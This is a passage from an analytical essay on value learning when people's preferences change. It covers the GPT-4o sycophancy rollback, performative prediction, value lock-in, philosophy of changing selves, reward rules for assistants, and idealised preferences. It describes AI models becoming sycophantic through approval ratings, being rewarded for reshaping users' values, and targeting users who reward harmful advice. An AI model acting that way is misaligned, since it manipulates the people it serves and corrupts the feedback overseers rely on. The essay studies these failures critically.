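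OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. The clickbait example predicts this weakness for a short horizon.

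The way OpenAI tested the update made the problem harder to catch. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but a small group of users seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, so it shared a weakness with the training. If users reward a model for agreeing with them, their ratings won't reveal the mistake.

The episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It also doesn't show that anyone's values changed in the few days before the company began withdrawing the update. But Sharma and colleagues found extra approval for conversations in which people hand their moral judgements to the system, so training on real users' ratings could also encourage people to do this.

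### Drift with no reward for influence

Suppose a developer solves this problem, so that the assistant gets no credit for winning Alice's approval and only has to predict what she wants. Its predictions can still change her if it acts on them. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that affect the outcomes they are meant to predict. For example, if a bank thinks a borrower is likely to default, it may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

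When a model's predictions affect the data, developers usually respond by retraining. They release a model, collect the data people produce while using it, fit a new model to those data, and repeat. This process reaches a stable point if retraining on the data collected while a model is in use gives back the same model. The model's predictions then fit the behaviour they helped to cause.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

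ε × β / γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by a given amount, and β/γ limits how far the best-fitting settings can move in response. Both β and γ describe the loss function, the formula that measures prediction error. β limits how quickly its slope can change, and γ is its minimum curvature. If ε × β/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable point, so less than a thousandth of the original distance is left after ten rounds.

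Retraining can fail to converge if the data respond too strongly to the model's predictions or the loss function lacks the right shape. A simple example is when people do the opposite of what the model predicts. If every driver avoids a road that is forecast to be busy, the road is empty. The retrained model then predicts a clear road, and everyone comes back. Retraining alternates between the two forecasts forever.

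Reward models are neural networks, whose loss functions usually don't have the required shape as a function of the network's settings. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore redefines the problem so that the data depend on the model's predictions rather than its settings. A bigger concern for value learning is that Perdomo and colleagues assume that people have no memory. In their framework, the same model always produces the same data, whichever models came before it. But if earlier versions of an assistant have changed Alice, restoring the original version may not undo the change.

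### Why a stable point may not be the best one

A stable point is where retraining stops, which is a weaker property than being right about what people originally wanted. It may not even give the lowest prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In a simplified version, a forecast of 50% leaves the chance of heads at 70%, and higher forecasts raise it:

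chance of heads = 0.70 + 0.20 × (forecast − 0.50)

If the developer starts with a forecast of 70%, heads come up 74% of the time. A new forecast of 74% raises this to 74.8%, and repeated retraining settles at 75%, where the forecast and the outcomes agree. The average squared error there is 0.1875. A forecast of 83.3% has a lower error, 0.1833, even though heads then come up only 76.7% of the time. This forecast overstates the chance of heads, but it also makes heads more common, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

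With people, the predictor with the lowest error may achieve it partly by making them more predictable. The system would then have an incentive to influence people even though nobody rewards it for approval. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this influence, because each round treats the current data as fixed and fits the model to them. Perdomo and colleagues also show that, with a suitable loss function, every stable point lies close to the point with the lowest error when the data respond only weakly to the model. But a point near the lowest error isn't necessarily near what people would have chosen without the system. In the coin example, both 75% and 76.7% are above the starting value of 70%.

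### How a small error can grow

As a hypothetical illustration, suppose a number measures how much weight Alice gives to pleasure over health, and the assistant always overestimates this number by b. Alice responds by moving a fraction k of the way from her original value to the assistant's estimate. The assistant then estimates her new value, again too high by b.

If x is how far she has moved from her original value, the estimate is x + b above that value, so each round gives

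new x = k × (x + b)

The shift stops growing when x = k × (x + b), which gives x = kb / (1 − k). With a bias of 0.1, the results are:

| Fraction moved (k) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | none; it keeps growing |

When k is 0.5, Alice's final shift is as large as the assistant's original error. When k is 0.9, it is nine times as large, and when k is 1, it never stops growing. After one round, the shifts in the last two cases are 0.09 and 0.10, so someone running a short trial could easily miss the difference. In this example, k plays the same role as the product in Perdomo and colleagues' condition, which is why the drift settles only when k is below 1.

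A developer who checked the estimate against Alice's latest feedback would not detect the drift. The assistant's estimate of her current values is always off by exactly 0.1, even when those values have moved 0.9 from where they began. To detect the drift, the developer would need a record of Alice's original values or a comparison group.

The calculation assumes that Alice always stays tied to her original value, much like the settled dispositions in Kiley and Vaisey's account of survey answers. If each change instead becomes her new starting point, she moves by k × b every round and never stops. With k at 0.5 and b at 0.1, that is 0.05 per round, or a full point after twenty rounds. Whether people return to a baseline therefore affects how often a system should refresh its data, and it can also determine whether a small, steady error has a limited or unlimited effect.

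We can't get k from the studies of conversations with AI. They measured the effect of a few minutes' exposure, but k is how far someone's values move between one version of a system and the next, which could involve months of use. The bias might also change between versions. If developers removed it and left only random errors averaging zero, Alice's value would wander around its original position as long as k was below 1.

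### When many people train the same system

Most assistants learn from many people at once, and a shared model can change people's values even when it estimates their average correctly. Suppose Alice's value is 0 and Bob's is 1 on some scale, and a model trained on both estimates 0.5 for everyone. If each moves halfway towards that estimate, Alice ends up at 0.25 and Bob at 0.75. The average is still 0.5, so the model looks accurate and training wouldn't change its estimate, but the difference between Alice and Bob has halved.

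*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that loops like this could cause lock-in, where present values or beliefs become so entrenched that they are unlikely to be revised later. It supports this with a mathematical model, a simulation and data from real conversations.

In the mathematical model, a group of people and one AI system try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes her own noisy observations and reports her overall belief to the AI. The AI combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. People treat it as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they have already told the AI. If Alice is fairly confident of something, the AI may repeat her belief back to her, and she becomes more confident without any new evidence. She then reports her higher confidence to the AI.

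Whether this matters depends on how much the two sides trust each other. With N − 1 people and one AI, beliefs fail to reach the truth if

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

where λ1 is how much weight the AI gives to each person's reported belief and λ2 is how much weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 1 means taking the other side's stated confidence at face value. With 100 people, weights only slightly above 0.1 on both sides are enough. Above the threshold, the weight of recycled beliefs grows exponentially while fresh observations accumulate at a steady rate. Early errors therefore become harder and harder to correct.

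Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that large groups won't necessarily cross the threshold, because people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows. A personal model trained on Alice alone would replace one large loop with a small one. The condition would then be λ1 × λ2 > 1, so at least one side would have to trust the other more than itself. This is much harder to meet, but someone who leaves moral questions entirely to an AI might meet it.

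The model covers questions of fact, such as the true value of an unknown quantity. If Alice is deciding how much pleasure should count against health, there may be no true answer. The same mechanism could still make people more certain of a shared view than their own experience justifies, but we would need a separate argument to call that view false.

### Evidence for lock-in

Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 agents by giving a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, different opinions taken from Reddit. In each round, the agents consulted an authority and updated their views. The authority was the same language model, and it learned its views from the agents. On all four topics, which included whether population decline is good for future generations, the agents' opinions started out varied and converged near one end of the scale.

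This result is stronger than simple averaging would produce. On one topic, the agents' average rose from about 0.5 to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the authority had only reported the average, the agents would have converged near 0.5, so something else probably moved them, perhaps a bias in the language model that played every part. In that case, the simulation resembles the biased assistant above as much as it resembles people repeating one another's views. The agents also received no new evidence from outside the loop, whereas real people usually do.

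For real-world data, Qiu and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that gave people access to OpenAI's models. They analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how widely the concepts were spread across the tree. Their main analysis covers concepts related to morality, politics or religion. They asked whether diversity fell over time, and whether the trend turned downward when OpenAI replaced older models with new versions trained on more recent human data.

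On the first question, the diversity of value-related concepts fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The evidence on new versions was more consistent. On the main measure of diversity, the trend turned downward at all three updates in the data, although the results for one update depended on the measure used.

Such turns could come from a change in who was using the site, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1% of users and allowed for differences between individuals. All six analyses linked updates to lower diversity, but only two results were statistically significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07). The analyses also overlap heavily, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

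For these reasons, Qiu and colleagues say that the data partially support their hypothesis. They could not rule out every other cause of the fall in diversity after the updates. A new version differs from the old one in more than its training data. If it is better at certain tasks, people may bring it more of those tasks, which would narrow the range of concepts without any feedback loop.

Changes in what people write about also may not match changes in their values. Someone who used to ask about abortion, war and prayer and now asks only about abortion has become less diverse by this measure, though her opinions on all three may be unchanged. And if a group kept discussing every topic while its members came to agree on all of them, the measure would not detect the change.

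Qiu and colleagues call for randomised experiments, which AI companies could run on their own products and outside researchers could run with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To isolate the loop's effect, an experiment could give some people a model retrained on their own group's messages and others an equally new model retrained on a different group's. Both groups would have the benefits of an update, but only the first would hear its own views repeated.

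## Which version of a changing person should count?

An experiment could show how far a chatbot had changed Alice's values, but not whether it should order her dinner based on the values she had in March or the ones she has in June. Philosophers have long argued about such conflicts, usually in cases where someone makes plans that her later self will have to live with.

A simple answer is that a person's wants should count equally whenever she has them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls this temporal neutrality. He points out that if what is good for people is getting what they want, temporal neutrality implausibly gives them reason to satisfy wants that they have lost and will never have again. A woman who longed to drive trains when she was seven would have some reason to become a train driver at forty, even if the idea now bores her.

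Timing affects people's judgements even when their values stay the same. Parfit imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. He doesn't know whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, in either case without anaesthetic. Most people in his place would hope for the ten hours, because the pain would be over. Before either operation, though, they would presumably have chosen the single hour, even though they disliked pain just as much then. A system that collected ratings only afterwards might therefore give past suffering too little weight.

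### A promise to an earlier self

Some past commitments do seem to keep their force. In another of Parfit's cases, a young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. "I regard my ideals as essential to me," he says, and if he loses them she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document. She refuses, because she made her promise to the young man and only he could release her.

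Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, explains why Parfit approves of her refusal. Parfit holds that being the same person over time depends on psychological connections, such as memories, projects and character traits. These connections come in degrees and weaken over the years. When they are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, and a promise to the earlier self becomes much like a promise to someone who has died.

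Alice's assistant is in a similar position to the wife, since Alice told it in March to refuse what she might ask for later. But only three months have passed, and changing her mind about food leaves most of Alice's connections to her earlier self intact. So Parfit's reasoning would give the assistant much weaker grounds for refusing her.

Beck's main objection is that if the older Russian is too different from the younger one to release his wife from her promise, then the younger one was also too different to have the right to give away the older one's land. A defender of Parfit could reply that the young man promised nothing himself, since the land passes by law and his wife's promise binds only her. This reply defends the promise, but the legal document still lets one self give away what belongs to another. Beck also points out that the wife has probably changed over twenty years, so her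 own promise may have lapsed. And the older Russian still has many of the memories and traits of his youth, which should leave him some right to release her.

The case may be persuasive partly because readers sympathize with the young man's ideals. In a case with the same structure, a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give his estate away, then becomes a socialist in middle age and wants to give it away. Fewer people would probably admire this wife for refusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes research in which people saw a change in someone as more drastic when it was bad or unwanted. So when the Russian calls his older self "corrupted", he may be expressing disapproval of that self's values as much as judging how far they are from his own.

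### Choosing without knowing what you will value

The Russian had a fair idea of what he might become. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people facing some choices can't have even that. An experience is epistemically transformative if nobody can know what it is like without having it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of tasting durian for the first time. An experience is personally transformative if it radically changes someone's core preferences, values or goals. Paul's main example, becoming a parent, is both.

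A standard way to choose under uncertainty is to calculate what each option is worth on average, as with a gamble. Paul argues that someone deciding whether to have a child can't do this, because the value of being a parent depends largely on what it is like, which she can't yet know. She also can't tell how her preferences will change, so the value she assigns to parenthood now may differ from the one she would assign as a parent.

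One objection to Paul's thesis is that people can learn a good deal about an experience from similar ones. Elizabeth Harman suggests that helping to raise a much younger sibling gives someone evidence about parenthood. Paul replies that a person who learns enough this way has already had the transformative experience, so becoming a parent no longer transforms her. The reply is consistent, but it makes the thesis harder to test, because any experience that someone could foresee no longer counts as an example.

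Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa object that people can know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. They imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they can't describe. It seems rational to look. Paul answers that someone who looks for this reason is not choosing based on what the experience is like. She adds that to choose authentically about their own lives, people must judge for themselves how much the outcomes are worth, rather than borrow other people's valuations.

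This answer shifts the argument from rationality to authenticity, which some people will care about less. An assistant with reports from millions of parents might predict fairly well how satisfied a new parent would be. These reports can reduce a chooser's ignorance, but they can't show whether she should trust the standards that the experience would give her. The mystery box example is persuasive only because we assume that people judge the box by standards they already had. If looking inside made people love boxes, their unanimous praise would be no better evidence than converts' satisfaction with their sect.

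### Averaging the selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who spent a long time deciding whether to adopt a child, proposes counting all of a person's selves. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he suggests that someone facing such a choice should treat herself as a collective whose members have different values. Each past, present and future self scores the options, and she chooses the one with the highest weighted average. If she doesn't know what she will value later, she can estimate it from the values of people who have already made the choice.

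*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* describes someone who would welcome a job with frequent travel at 20 but strongly prefer to travel only occasionally at 40. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the younger self gives a travelling job 60 points and a desk job 20, while the older self gives them 20 and 50. If both selves count equally, the travelling job averages 40 and the desk job 35, so she should take the travelling job. The desk job scores higher only if the younger self gets less than about 43% of the weight.

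The result depends on comparing points across selves, and Paul objected in 2022 that such comparisons may not be meaningful. If the older self had used a scale twice as wide, her scores would be 40 and 100. The averages would become 50 for the travelling job and 60 for the desk job, although neither self's ranking had changed. Pettigrew answers by using what he calls matching intervals to put the selves' scores on a common scale. A difference that matters equally to both selves could serve as the unit. If avoiding a toothache is worth 10 points to the younger self and 20 to the older one, we should halve the older one's scores. This works if a toothache matters equally to both, but we can't tell from the scores whether it does.

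Paul also objects that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. This is the starting point of Pettigrew's theory, and he could reply that it suits Paul's own cases particularly well. If a woman can't imagine what being a parent would be like, she may have to consider her future self's interests much as she would someone else's.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that a person who reconsiders the weights at each decision may make an inconsistent plan. At 20 she might give her older self half the weight and start saving for a house, then at 30 give that older self less weight and spend the money. They doubt that weights and scores can be separated, since a person's score for a future in which she has changed may already reflect how much she cares about that future self.

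### Eight rules for an assistant

Pettigrew's theory is for people making their own decisions. An assistant faces an extra difficulty because its actions can determine which future selves exist to be counted. The philosopher R. A. Briggs suggests giving weight only to the preferences a person actually comes to have, not to those she might have had. That restriction is sensible for someone planning her own life, but an assistant that followed it could win support for a plan by changing her so that she comes to like it.

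Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules that an assistant could follow. Each rule specifies which versions of a person judge the assistant's actions.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Appeal | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | At each moment, the person as she is then | She is the one living through it | Changing her pays if her new self gives high enough scores for long enough |
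| Final reward | The person at the end judges everything that happened | People often judge better in hindsight | The system can override every earlier objection by winning over the last self |
| Initial reward | The person at the start judges everything | New values cannot raise the score merely by being easier to satisfy | It can entrench her first values or make her later self miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | At each moment, the person as she would have been without the system | It allows for ordinary growth | It ignores better values that she could reach only with help, and it can still reward influence |
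| Constrained real-time reward | The current self, but the system must leave her development unchanged | The system can serve her without influencing her | It rules out good influence and may leave little to do |
| Myopic reward | The current self judges only the next action | The system gains nothing from changes that pay off later | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system cannot plan |
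| Privileged reward | One chosen version judges everything | It works well if the designer chooses the right version | Someone has to choose, and the system may still change her away from that version |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | Every version she could become compares the result with inaction | No version does worse than if the system had done nothing | A single objecting version can block help |

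The case of Bob, the sceptic a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, shows how much the choice of rule matters. As before, sceptical Bob scores each exposure to conspiracy material at −100, and believing Bob scores it at 100. Suppose both versions score inaction at 0, and the system shows him the material ten times.

The total is again 800 under the real-time rule, because the believer judges every exposure after the first. It is 1,000 under the final rule, because the believer judges all ten, and −1,000 under the initial rule, because the sceptic does. The exposures are the same under each rule, so the totals differ only because of who judges them.

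Averaging does not avoid the problem. If each version of Bob scores all ten steps and we weight the versions by how long they last, the average is 0.1 × (−1,000) + 0.9 × 1,000 = 800, the same as under the real-time rule. Influencing Bob scores higher than not influencing him whenever the believer has more than half the weight. A system can give the believer most of the weight by converting Bob early, because the believer then lasts longer.

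The other rules mostly prevent Bob's conversion. Without the system he would stay a sceptic, so the natural-shifts rule favours inaction and the constrained rule forbids the conversion. Under the myopic rule, the immediate loss of 100 is enough to prevent it. Privileged reward gives either result, depending on which version of Bob the designer chooses. Unambiguous improvement permits only inaction, because the sceptic gives any exposure a negative score.

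Some of this protection depends on what Bob believes at the start. If he is already a believer when the system learns what he wants, the best policy under the initial rule is to show him conspiracy material forever. If he then returned to scepticism, the best policy would be to convert him again. Carroll and colleagues add that retraining the system from time to time might not help, because if it keeps Bob a believer, he will go on asking for the same material.

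Some existing training methods resemble these rules, though they were not designed with them in mind. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on people's clicks come close to real-time reward. When people rate a chatbot's answer after reading it, the training resembles final reward, because the answer can influence how they judge it. If the training considers only the next answer, it also resembles myopic reward. These comparisons depend on strong simplifications. In practice, a reward model usually mixes judgements from many people in many states of mind. Carroll and colleagues suggest that such a mixture is best seen as a privileged reward, though one that nobody deliberately chose.

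### When serving the first self changes it

Carroll and colleagues use an example adapted from Parfit to show why the initial rule is not a safe way to respect what someone asked for. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he lives as a poet, he finds he dislikes it.

Under the initial rule, the assistant encourages Derek to become a poet and then keeps encouraging him. As a poet he scores his life at −10 per step, so ten steps total −100 by his own current judgement. The assistant still counts this as a success because it judges the outcome by his initial values, under which he wanted to be a poet. Living as a poet, as he asked to, makes him stop wanting that life, but the rule does not reward the assistant for changing his values.

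The natural-shifts rule has the same result. Without the assistant, Derek would never try poetry and would keep his ambition, so the ambitious Derek remains the judge. The final rule has a stranger result, because its best policy is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop. He then gives up poetry, recovers his old ambition, and judges his miserable years as a poet to have been worthwhile.

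That doesn't mean the assistant should leave Derek alone. He said he wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, and some people do accept unhappiness for their work. A defender of the initial rule could say that the assistant took him at his word. But Derek said this before he knew what a poet's life was like, which is the kind of ignorance Paul describes. The assistant also keeps encouraging him after he has found out.

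In a second example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. His assistant can persuade him to aim for three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. His original self would give this result a perfect score of 0. The new Charlie scores it at −5, because he is anxious and still misses his new target of three.

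### What every version could accept

Carroll and colleagues designed unambiguous improvement to allow some influence without having to decide which self is right. The assistant may follow a policy only if, for every evaluative state the person could reach,

expected score of the policy ≥ expected score of inaction

where both scores use that state's own reward function. Among the policies that pass, the assistant must choose one that no other passing policy beats for one version of the person without being worse for another. It never has to compare one version's points with another's, so Paul's objection about comparisons between selves doesn't arise.

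This rule sometimes permits substantial help. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The present Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the assistant may encourage either career. The rule might also permit helping Alice. If she would have bought a burger anyway, an assistant that found her an equally tasty one with less salt would do better than inaction by both her March and her June standards.

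But the rule gives no way to choose between cooking and teaching, even though that choice will decide who Taylor becomes. It also gives a veto to every version of a person that the system could produce, even one that never exists. Suppose a mathematics tutor becomes persuasive enough to make a pupil despise mathematics. The pupil who could result might object to ordinary lessons, so the tutor would have to stop giving them. A system that gains a new power to influence people can therefore lose permission to do harmless things it could already do.

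The rule can also be too permissive, because it compares results with those of inaction and does not separately check how the system achieved them. It allows the assistant to frighten Charlie into aiming for three units, because every possible Charlie would rather drink two units than one, even after allowing for the anxiety. Carroll and colleagues mark this result as hard to assess. Someone who thinks that people have a claim not to be frightened into better habits would object more strongly, but the rule would count that objection only if Charlie's scores already included it.

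### Why a fuller model does not settle the question

One could try to avoid choosing between Alice's selves by treating her evaluative state as one more fact about the world, like her blood pressure. A single reward function could then use this fact as an input and would never have to change. The same device made a fixed core of preferences fit any history Alice might have.

The enlarged description of the world includes Bob's change from sceptic to believer, but the designer still has to choose a score for the step where the system converts him. As a sceptic he scores the step at −100, and as a believer he scores it at 100. If she always uses the score given by Bob as he is at the start of the step, she has adopted the real-time rule, perhaps without noticing.

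Carroll and colleagues prove that a designer can turn any rule that scores complete histories into an ordinary reward function. The system records everything that has happened and receives no reward until the last step, when it receives the history's total score. For Bob's ten exposures, that score would be 800, 1,000 or −1,000, depending on whether the designer chose real-time, final or initial reward. Since the method works for all of these rules, it gives no reason to prefer any of them.

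Very different kinds of influence can also produce the same scores. Suppose a child hates her first reading lesson and scores it at −100, then comes to love books and scores each later lesson at 100. A recruit to a sect might give its meetings exactly the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make the point with Bob and the tired woman whose personal trainer nudges her to exercise. If nudging her is right and converting Bob is wrong, a rule that considers only the scores and the effects of actions cannot be correct in both cases, because it must treat them alike.

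One could object that the model leaves out the facts that matter. The child learns things that are true and can stop reading when she likes, while the sect may lie to the recruit and cut him off from his friends. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could identify and record everything relevant in practice. Their doubt seems right for a general-purpose assistant, which will face cases that nobody anticipated. Still, the argument shows only that these scores and transitions are not enough to distinguish the teacher from the sect. Facts about how a change came about might be enough, but someone would have to decide which of those facts matter, and they could not work that out from the scores, however much data they had.

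### Acceptable help without a best answer

None of the eight rules works well everywhere, and Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no single correct definition of optimal help for someone whose values change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help friends, pupils and patients in acceptable ways without a theory of changing selves, and AI systems might manage it too. They compare the problem to combining the preferences of different people, where societies still make decisions together despite impossibility results.

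Their examples give this some support. They labelled the best policy under each rule in five cases, including those of Bob, Derek and Charlie. The constrained rule and unambiguous improvement never led to behaviour they marked as undesirable, while each of the other six rules did at least once. Rejecting bad help therefore seems easier than defining the best help. But the constrained rule led to inaction in all five cases and unambiguous improvement did in four, so an assistant that followed either rule would often do nothing. The labels are also the researchers' own judgements, as they acknowledge, about simple cases they built to expose failures.

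The comparison with voting is less reassuring. An election can be fair without a perfect way of counting votes, partly because the voters exist before the count, but an assistant that influences Alice helps shape the person who will judge it. If "acceptable" means acceptable to Alice afterwards, then soothing away her worries about her diet counts as acceptable, because she is content once they are gone. The change has to be acceptable to someone else as well, such as Alice as she was in March or an outsider who knows how it happened, which again raises the question of who should count.

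Human helpers also work under limits that may explain much of their success. A friend who talks Alice out of her diet has limited time and skill, and Alice can ask other friends what they think. Training adjusts an assistant thousands of times to get better reactions, which nobody does to a friend, and any gap in the assistant's standard of acceptable help can become a way to score well. Such a gap can be narrow, as with the chatbots that learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful advice.

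These are reasons to doubt that a standard which works between friends will still work when a system is optimised to meet it, but they don't show that designers need a complete theory first. When Alice asks for fast food in June, her assistant could remind her of what she said in March, ask whether she wants to lift the ban for one evening or for good, and then do as she says. This would disappoint the Alice of March, and the reminder might annoy the Alice of June. Many people would probably find this reasonable, though they might disagree about how often the assistant should remind her, or whether it should make her wait a day before lifting the ban for good.

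## Would idealised preferences give a fixed target?

An idealised preference is what a person would want under improved conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. When the assistant reminds Alice in June of what she said in March, it gives her one consideration she may have overlooked. Some philosophers would imagine her aware of all such considerations and ask what she would want then.

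Idealised preferences appeal to people who work on value learning because they might give a system a fixed target even though Alice keeps changing her mind. If the Alice of March and the Alice of June would want the same dinner once they knew everything relevant, the assistant could serve that shared preference. In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this would be a privileged reward, with the ideal Alice as the chosen version. But if the two Alices would still disagree after learning and reflecting on everything relevant, the target changes as Alice changes.

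### What a fully informed person would want

The philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known version in 1986. On his account, something is good for a person if a fully informed and rational version of her would want the actual person to want it. His example is Lonnie, who feels ill while travelling abroad and craves milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are good for him.

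The formula needs two versions of the person because what an informed self wants for herself may be wrong for the actual person. An Alice who already knew the state of her arteries would have no use for a check-up, but she would still want the real Alice, who doesn't know, to go for one.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who thought that the people best placed to rank two pleasures are those who know both. Actual wants can be a poor guide because someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it, yet love it once she tries it. On these theories, her informed desire for pineapple makes it good for her and isn't just a sign that it is.

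In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed a different way to idealise a person's desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind as vividly as she can, and the desires that survive count as rational. A woman who avoids all dogs because one bit her when she was four might lose her aversion this way, without anyone telling her what she ought to want. But vividness can also destroy reasonable desires. Someone who kept picturing her friends' digestion in detail might stop wanting to have dinner with them.

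For David Lewis (1989), something is a value if we would be disposed to want to want it, given the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. Alice would have to imagine thoroughly what a healthy old age would be like, but she would not have to know everything.

Michael Smith (1994) made the boldest claim, that fully rational people, with true beliefs and coherent desires, would converge in what they want done in any given circumstances. Fully rational versions of Alice in March, Alice in June and Bob would then all agree. Smith accepted that without this convergence, nobody has reasons of the kind he was describing. In support, he pointed to the agreement that moral argument has already produced, for instance over slavery. That is some evidence, but the people who have come to agree share most of their psychology and much of their history, so their agreement is weak evidence of what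 every possible rational agent would want.

A value learner needs the ideal selves that Alice might become to agree with one another, although it could manage if Alice and Bob disagreed. Railton's formula alone does not guarantee that Alice's ideal selves would agree.

### Extrapolating everyone at once

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes idealised preferences as the goal for an AI system far more capable than any person. He starts with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. The AI would work out people's volitions from detailed models of their minds.

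The proposal asks what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but tells himself that Steve is dangerous. Fred also hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This step relies on wishes about one's own wishes, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt made central to his account of what makes someone a person. The proposal includes growing up together because people form their views with other people, and a Fred who had reflected alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what he might become.

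The AI would start from everyone alive at the time. Its programmers would get no extra say, since Yudkowsky thinks they have no special claim to one. He would let the extrapolated majority decide whether to include chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is unpredictability, as when chance events decide whether Alice ends up favouring pleasure or health. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when she would complain whether or not she got the burger. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now.

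Where people disagree, Yudkowsky would weigh how strong and clear each preference is, as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60%. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing about something specific. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He thinks that would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying it. Where the AI cannot predict what people would decide, it should leave the options open and wait.

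Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, illustrates this with pizza toppings. Nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips by a runaway AI, but people would still differ about toppings. An AI following the proposal should prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with people's choice of toppings.

The method of combining people matters a great deal. One suggestion, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an imaginary parliament in which delegates for different views bargain. Bargainers need to know what happens if talks fail, and in one version a randomly chosen delegate takes control of everything. Arbital describes a flaw that Thomas Cederborg found in this. Suppose 1% of people really want everyone else to suffer, and that this would be 100 times as bad for the others as a good future would be good. If talks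 fail, the others can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

which is slightly worse than getting nothing at all. The 1% could therefore demand almost everything in exchange for doing no harm. Arbital says that Yudkowsky accepts this as a decisive reason to reject that starting point.

Yudkowsky also concedes that if 80% of extrapolated humanity turned out to be selfish, they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He refuses to build in a bill of rights, because that would put the programmers' judgement above everyone else's. As a safeguard, he considers a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or stop it.

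He also intends the procedure as a starting point that could be used to rewrite itself, and he admits that different reasonable starting points might lead to different stable results, each the best by its own standard. He finds this acceptable as long as every result is a good place to live. He may be right, but accepting this means giving up on a single fixed target and letting the programmers partly determine which result people get.

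### Can one mind compare every life?

To advise the real Alice, an ideal Alice must know what each life open to her would be like. In a 1994 article, David Sobel doubted that any single mind could know this. Reading reports would not be enough if some lives must be lived to be understood, as Paul argues about parenthood. Living them one after another would not work either, because earlier lives would affect how later ones felt. A sheltered religious life, for example, must feel different to someone who remembers twenty years as a film star.

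She might instead forget each life before starting the next and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a thousand lives at once would be a strange new experience, and she might not weigh them fairly in that state. Sobel also worried that, when advising Alice, she might see Alice's ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and wish it to end.

Connie Rosati added in 1995 that nobody experiences a life neutrally. A timid person and a bold one who live through the same polar expedition learn different things about what it is like. To appreciate every possible life, the ideal Alice would need incompatible traits. And if she shed some of Alice's own traits to appreciate more lives, Alice could reasonably ask why this person's advice should matter to her.

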